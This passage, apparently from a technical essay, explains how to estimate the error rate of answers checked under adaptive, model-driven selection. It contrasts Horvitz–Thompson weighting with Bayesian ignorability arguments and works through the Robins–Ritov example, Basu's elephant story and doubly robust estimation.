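Appeals present another difficulty because they reveal only errors, and only the ones users successfully appeal. An item that nobody appealed may still be wrong. Machine learning researchers call learning from this kind of data positive and unlabeled learning. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* defines the relevant propensity as the probability that a positive case is labelled, given its features. It gives the example of a sick person whose decision to visit a doctor depends on their finances and how severe their symptoms are.

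A random audit can help estimate the probability that users appeal an error. Suppose users have successfully appealed 100 wrong answers, and an audit that selects answers regardless of appeals finds 20 errors, five of which users had also appealed. This suggests that users appeal about a quarter of errors, so the 100 appeals represent about 400 errors in total. With only five matches, this estimate is very rough. If some groups of users appeal at different rates, the operator would also need a separate estimate for each group.

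Finally, the inspectors may be wrong. Suppose they see the reliability model's rating and look less carefully at items it calls safe, so they find 90% of the errors in the risky items they check but only 60% in the safe ones. Even with correct selection probabilities, the weighted estimate is 540 + 240 = 780 errors, or 7.8% instead of 10%. Retraining on these results would also make safe items look safer than they are. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It recommends consulting experts and, in some cases, running a planned experiment. The operator could have more careful inspectors repeat a random sample of completed checks without seeing the rating or the first result. The sample has to include items the first inspector passed, because those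 items contain the missed errors.

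## Does a Bayesian need the selection probabilities at all?

A Bayesian can get the right error rate in the running example without using the selection probabilities. They start with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible value of an unknown quantity. They then multiply each probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if that value were true, and rescale the results to get the posterior.

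Suppose the prior makes every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely in each group. After checks find 300 errors in 1,000 risky items and 20 in 400 safe ones, the posterior mean error rates are 30.0% and 5.2%. We can then estimate the overall error rate without using the selection probabilities, 0.5 and 0.05, by applying these means to the unchecked items and adding the 320 known errors. The estimate is 10.2%, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points.

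### Why the probabilities drop out

Write $\theta(x)$ for the unknown probability that an item with features $x$ is wrong. The likelihood is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} e_i^{A_i}(1-e_i)^{1-A_i} \;\times \prod_{i:\,A_i=1} \theta(X_i)^{Y_i}\,(1-\theta(X_i))^{1-Y_i}.$$

The selection probabilities are all in the first product, which doesn't contain $\theta$. This product multiplies the likelihood by the same number for every candidate $\theta$, so it cancels when the analyst rescales the posterior. Donald Rubin set out the conditions for this in 1976 and called it ignorability.

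Some Bayesians go further and say that an analyst *should* ignore the selection probabilities, because of the likelihood principle. *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples* (Berger, 2024) states the principle as follows. All the information an experiment gives about $\theta$ is in the likelihood of the data actually observed, and proportional likelihoods contain the same information. Berger's example is two scientists who watch the same experiment produce nine successes and three failures. The one who planned to stop after 12 trials gets a p-value of 0.073, and the one who planned to stop at the third failure gets 0.034. Both likelihoods are proportional to $\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$, so under the principle their different plans shouldn't affect what they conclude about $\theta$. Allan Birnbaum showed in 1962 that the principle follows from two others that most statisticians then accepted.

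The argument also covers a controller that retrains, because earlier results change $e_i$ but $e_i$ still doesn't contain $\theta$. The argument is compatible with the finding of Nie and colleagues that adaptive checking biases a group's average downwards. They average over repeated runs with the true rate fixed, whereas the Bayesian averages over groups with the same results. For example, suppose the error rates of many groups follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has an average of 10%, and the analyst uses this as the prior. After ten checks without an error, the posterior average is 5%. The true rates of all groups with ten clean checks also average 5%, whether or not the controller then abandons them.

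David MacKay used the likelihood argument in 1992 to dismiss the worry that active learning biases what a model learns.

### The conditions

*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) separates two conditions for ignorability. The first is selection on observables, which means the model includes every feature that drove selection. The second is that the priors for outcomes and selection are independent, so learning the selection probabilities wouldn't change beliefs about $\theta$.

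The outcome model also has to be right. In the earlier example of short, medium and long answers, a Bayesian who assumes the error rates follow a straight line and has plenty of data will become confident that they are 0%, 9% and 18%. Their average is 9%, but the true average is 15%.

The code checker's warnings break the condition about features. Among safe-looking items, the controller checked 26.6% of the wrong ones and only 3.9% of the right ones. A model without the warnings can't explain this difference, so the selection term depends on the outcome and no longer cancels. Sklar (2022), in *Sampling Bias Correction for Supervised Machine Learning*, derives the likelihood for such cases. If the sample includes wrong items with probability $s_1$ and right ones with probability $s_0$, each item in it has

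$$P(Y=1 \mid x, \text{in the sample}) = \frac{s_1\,\theta(x)}{s_1\,\theta(x) + s_0\,(1-\theta(x))}.$$

In Sklar's example, engineers have 2,000 photographs of lions and 400,000 of other things. To save computing time, they keep every lion and a quarter of the rest, which raises the share of lions from 0.5% to 2%. A Bayesian who puts $s_1 = 1$ and $s_0 = 0.25$ into the formula can recover the original share. So the selection probabilities matter when selection depends on the outcome, even under the likelihood principle.

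### The Robins–Ritov example

In 1997, James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example in which every driver of selection is on record and ignoring the probabilities still fails. Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, give a simpler version:

1. Each item has a very large number of features, say 100,000, and there are only 1,000 items.
2. For each item, the analyst tosses a biased coin to decide whether to observe the outcome. The chance of observing it, $\pi(x)$, is a complicated function of the features, but the analyst chose it and knows it exactly. It never falls below some small $\delta$.
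3. The unknown $\theta(x)$ can be almost any function of the features, and the goal is to estimate its average.

The same difficulty arises with even 20 yes-or-no features, which give about a million kinds of item. Suppose all kinds are equally common, and each is either always wrong or always right. The controller checks a fifth of the kinds with probability 0.5, and 30% of the kinds in that fifth are wrong. It checks the rest with probability 0.05, and 5% of the rest are wrong. These are the numbers of the running example, except that nobody has labelled the kinds "risky" or "safe". The 10,000 items are nearly all of different kinds, so 1,400 checks show whether an item is right or wrong for roughly 1,400 of the million kinds.

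The estimate then depends on how the analyst fills in the other 998,600:

| Method | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, each kind separately has a 50% chance of being wrong | 50.0% |
| Bayesian, all kinds share one unknown error rate | 22.9% |
| Bayesian, kinds with the same $e$ share an unknown error rate | 10% |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 10% |

With the prior that treats kinds separately, a check gives information only about its own kind, so the posterior is almost identical to the prior. The posterior's standard deviation is 0.05 points, so the analyst is extremely confident in the wrong answer. With the prior that uses a shared error rate, the analyst learns from the checks but applies the biased rate among checked kinds to all the others.

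Datta and Polson discuss a Bayesian solution in which the rates for different kinds of item vary around a common average. They prove that its estimate converges to the truth when outcomes are missing completely at random, meaning that selection is unrelated to errors. In that case, the raw error rate would also be fine.

Assuming that similar kinds have similar error rates would help little, because about 97% of kinds have no checked neighbour among the 20 that differ from them in a single feature. Robins and Wasserman argue that, with many features, we can learn much about other kinds from one check only if the prior makes $\theta$ extremely smooth, and that such a prior introduces a large bias of its own.

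Robins and Ritov's theorem states that no estimator that ignores $\pi$ can be uniformly consistent. A uniformly consistent estimator has a sample size beyond which it is probably close to the truth for every allowed $\theta$. An estimator without this property may still converge for each particular $\theta$, but there is no sample size at which the analyst can rely on it for all of them. Horvitz–Thompson has the property, and Robins and Wasserman give an interval that is valid for every $\theta$, the estimate plus or minus

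$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2N\delta^2}}.$$

This guarantee can be weak in practice. With 10,000 items, a minimum selection probability of 0.05 and 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$), the margin is 27 percentage points, while the usual approximate interval in the running example has a margin of 1.8 points.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) explains that the proof constructs an unfavourable distribution for each sample size. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ignoring the selection probabilities does much harm in a typical problem. But a checking controller is an unfavourable case by design, because it is supposed to give high selection probabilities to items that are wrong.

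### The belief hidden in an independent prior

Linero argues that using independent priors for $e$ and $\theta$ is a mistake even by Bayesian standards. He defines selection bias as the gap given by the covariance formula, $\mathrm{Cov}(e,\theta)/E[e]$. With independent priors and many features, the covariance is a sum of many unrelated terms that nearly cancel, so the prior puts almost all its probability on selection bias close to zero.

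In the example with a million kinds, either prior that ignores $e$ gives the gap an average of zero and a standard deviation of at most 0.064 points. The true gap is 12.9 points, or 200 standard deviations away. An analyst who chose such a prior to express ignorance would have ruled out the problem before seeing any data. Linero adds that the gap's definition doesn't involve the features, so measuring more of them shouldn't change beliefs about its size, but under independent priors it does.

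Linero tested the consequences in a related problem, estimating the effect of a treatment from 200 cases with 1,000 features each. With moderate selection bias, 95% intervals from the standard prior contained the true effect in 12% of runs, and with stronger bias they never did. Adding the predicted treatment as an extra input raised coverage to 95% or more in both settings. When the data followed the standard prior, however, the extra input raised the typical error from 0.08 to 0.11. He also found that strong correlations between features can reduce the problem, but saw little benefit in leaving out the correction even then.

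### Bayesian replies

The economist Christopher Sims, the Nobel prize winner in Robins and Wasserman's title, had defended the Bayesian approach. They report that one of his suggestions was to calculate $Z_i = A_iY_i/e_i$ for each item, discard the original data, and do a Bayesian analysis of the average $Z$. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is the plain average of these values, so the Bayesian result stays close to it. A related approach, which they say Sims didn't mention explicitly, is to choose a prior in which $\theta$ depends on $\pi$. They agree that both approaches work, but they find it odd for a Bayesian to throw away data, and they call choosing a prior just to reproduce a frequentist answer "frequentist pursuit".

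They also argue that a sincere Bayesian would have independent priors after asking whoever chose $\pi$ what they believed about $\theta$. $\pi$ and $\theta$ can still be correlated. For example, everyone may know that long answers are more often wrong and more often checked. If the prior for $\theta$ already allows for length, learning $\pi$ might add no information about $\theta$.

With a learned controller, this argument depends on what data the analyst has. The selection probability $e$ is high when a model trained on past checks predicts an error. An analyst who has the same past checks and can work out everything they imply might learn nothing from $e$, but one who has only the current items and their features would lose the model's forecast by ignoring $e$.

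Simpson (2022), in *On that example of Robins and Ritov*, keeps the independent prior and brings in the probabilities afterwards. He argues that a posterior describes the model's parameters, which have no automatic link to a population average, so the analyst may use the known sampling mechanism to make that link. If $N_j$ of the $N$ items are of kind $j$ and $m_j$ is that kind's posterior average, the natural estimate for the items in the data is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j m_j$. Simpson then imagines repeating the random selection and arrives at

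$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \frac{n_j}{e_j}\,m_j,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of checked items of kind $j$. This is close to Horvitz–Thompson.

Simpson's final step replaces $N_j$, which the analyst knows, with the noisy estimate $n_j/e_j$. Kinds without a check then get zero weight, so the prior's estimates for them drop out. The match with Horvitz–Thompson also requires a wide prior. In Simpson's model, the standard deviation is 1 for measurements and $\tau$ for the prior. For a kind with one check, $m_j$ is 99% of the measured value if $\tau = 10$, but half if $\tau = 1$. Simpson says he probably wouldn't go to this trouble in practice, and that in his applications he could model how the groups are related.

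The comments on *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discuss the same question. One commenter recast the problem as estimating how much treasure an island holds from the reports of spies who can see some places more easily than others. He argued that it is strange to ask a Bayesian for a guarantee that holds for every $\theta$. Such a guarantee makes sense if an adversary may have hidden the treasure where spies rarely succeed, but a Bayesian who suspects this should expect $\theta$ to depend on $\pi$ and choose a prior that allows for it. Another commenter replied that the same structure comes up constantly in causal inference without any adversary, and that useful information lies outside the likelihood.

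The Horvitz–Thompson derivation holds for any $\theta$, so the first commenter was wrong to suspect that the weighted estimate would often settle on a wrong value. But he was right that a small prior probability of dependence can be enough. In the example with a million kinds, the checks favour separate error rates for $e = 0.5$ and $e = 0.05$ over a single shared rate by more than $10^{20}$ to 1. Even a Bayesian who had thought a connection very unlikely would quickly change their mind, provided $e$ was in the log. The two commenters eventually agreed that a prior that depends on $\pi$ works, and that the idea behind it is essentially frequentist.

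### Basu's elephant

Correct selection probabilities can also produce absurd estimates. Berger retells a story that the statistician Debabrata Basu published in 1971. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but has time to weigh only one. Three years ago, an elephant named Sambo had the herd's average weight, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this isn't random sampling. They agree to choose Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4900.

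The draw selects Sambo, and the statistician loses his job after giving the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total, which is Sambo's weight multiplied by 100/99. If the draw had selected Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

Basu gave no weights, so suppose Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, Jumbo 6 and the herd 200, and that the old records give 3.8, 5.7 and 190. The table shows the estimated total in tonnes.

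| Estimator | If Sambo is weighed | If Jumbo is weighed |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz–Thompson | 4.04 | 29,400 |
| Hájek | 200 | 300 |
| Ratio to the old weights | 200 | 200 |
| Doubly robust, old weights as predictions | 190.2 | 1,660 |

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is unbiased because it averages exactly 200 tonnes over all possible draws, but no single draw gives an estimate close to 200. Basu was showing that unbiasedness alone isn't a good enough reason to use the estimator. Berger stresses that Basu wasn't attacking its practical use.

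Jaroslav Hájek's answer was to divide by a weighted sum. With only one elephant in the sample, its sampling weight cancels out, and the estimate is 50 times its body weight. This is no longer absurd, but the selection probabilities now play no part in calculating the estimate, which is the same as in the owner's original plan. The plan works because Sambo is of average weight. If Sambo had slimmed to 3 tonnes while the others stayed the same, the true total would be 199 tonnes, and the Hájek estimate would be 150 in 99 draws out of 100.

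Datta and Polson describe Hájek's more general version, which uses a second quantity whose total is known. With the elephants' old weights as that quantity, it gives 200 tonnes whichever elephant is drawn, because in this example every elephant has grown by the same proportion. The improvement comes from a good model of the outcomes. The doubly robust estimator uses the same records without any assumption about growth, so it multiplies Jumbo's extra 0.3 tonnes by 4,900.

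The story combines a single observation with a tiny selection probability unrelated to weight. An exploration floor and hundreds of checks prevent anything so extreme, and the Robins–Ritov example assumes a minimum probability for this reason. A milder version can still happen when a controller gives some items very low probabilities, as in Stripe's first attempt to monitor its fraud model.

### The probability as an input to the outcome model

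In practice, the two sides give much the same advice, which is to include the selection probability $e$ as an input to the outcome model. Because the controller's draw depends only on $e$ and a random number, checked items are a random sample of all items with the same $e$. Among those items, selection is unrelated to errors, even if $e$ depended on something that nobody stored. An outcome model that includes $e$ therefore satisfies the condition that failed when the warnings were missing. In the warning example, $e$ alone separates the safe-looking items with warnings from those without, so the model learns the correct error rate for each.

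Robins and Wasserman prefer an improved estimator to plain Horvitz–Thompson, which can exceed 100% and uses the features only through $\pi$. They fit a logistic regression to the checked items with $1/e$ as one of the inputs, then average its predictions over the whole population. Fitting by maximum likelihood sets the slope for that input so that

$$\sum_i \frac{A_i}{e_i}(Y_i - m_i) = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the correction in the doubly robust estimator. Since it is zero, the average prediction is already the doubly robust estimate. Linero reaches nearly the same model using a Bayesian approach, by adding a function of $e$ to $\theta$. He notes that $1/e$ is a good choice for frequentist guarantees, and that a flexible function of $e$ also avoids the hidden belief that there is no selection bias, because $e$ is a single number however many features there are.

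A Bayesian model with this input can also improve on weighting. In the warning example, the weighted interval excludes the true 10% whenever inspectors find no errors in their 72 checks of items without warnings. With a uniform prior, those 72 clean checks give a posterior mean of 1.4% for items without warnings, with a 95% interval that reaches 4.9%. The overall estimate is then about 9.5%, and its interval includes the true 10%. But the prior also pulls the estimate up when inspectors do find errors, so the overall estimate would average about 0.9 percentage points too high.

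The remaining disagreement is about the justification for using the propensity score. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) reports that some Bayesians still criticize the score as an unnatural way to describe how data arise. Others have built it into their methods. *Semiparametric Bayesian causal inference* (2018) proposes a prior that depends on the propensity score and shows that this prior gives efficient estimates under weaker conditions. *Robust Semiparametric Inference for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2025) instead corrects the posterior after fitting the outcome model.

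An operator who follows this advice needs a separate model to estimate the error rate. The reliability model can't take $e$ as an input when it scores a new item, because the controller calculates $e$ from that score. Retraining may also change the probabilities, so that items that used to get 0.05 may get 0.5, and a relationship between $e$ and errors learned under one controller may not hold for items scored by the next.
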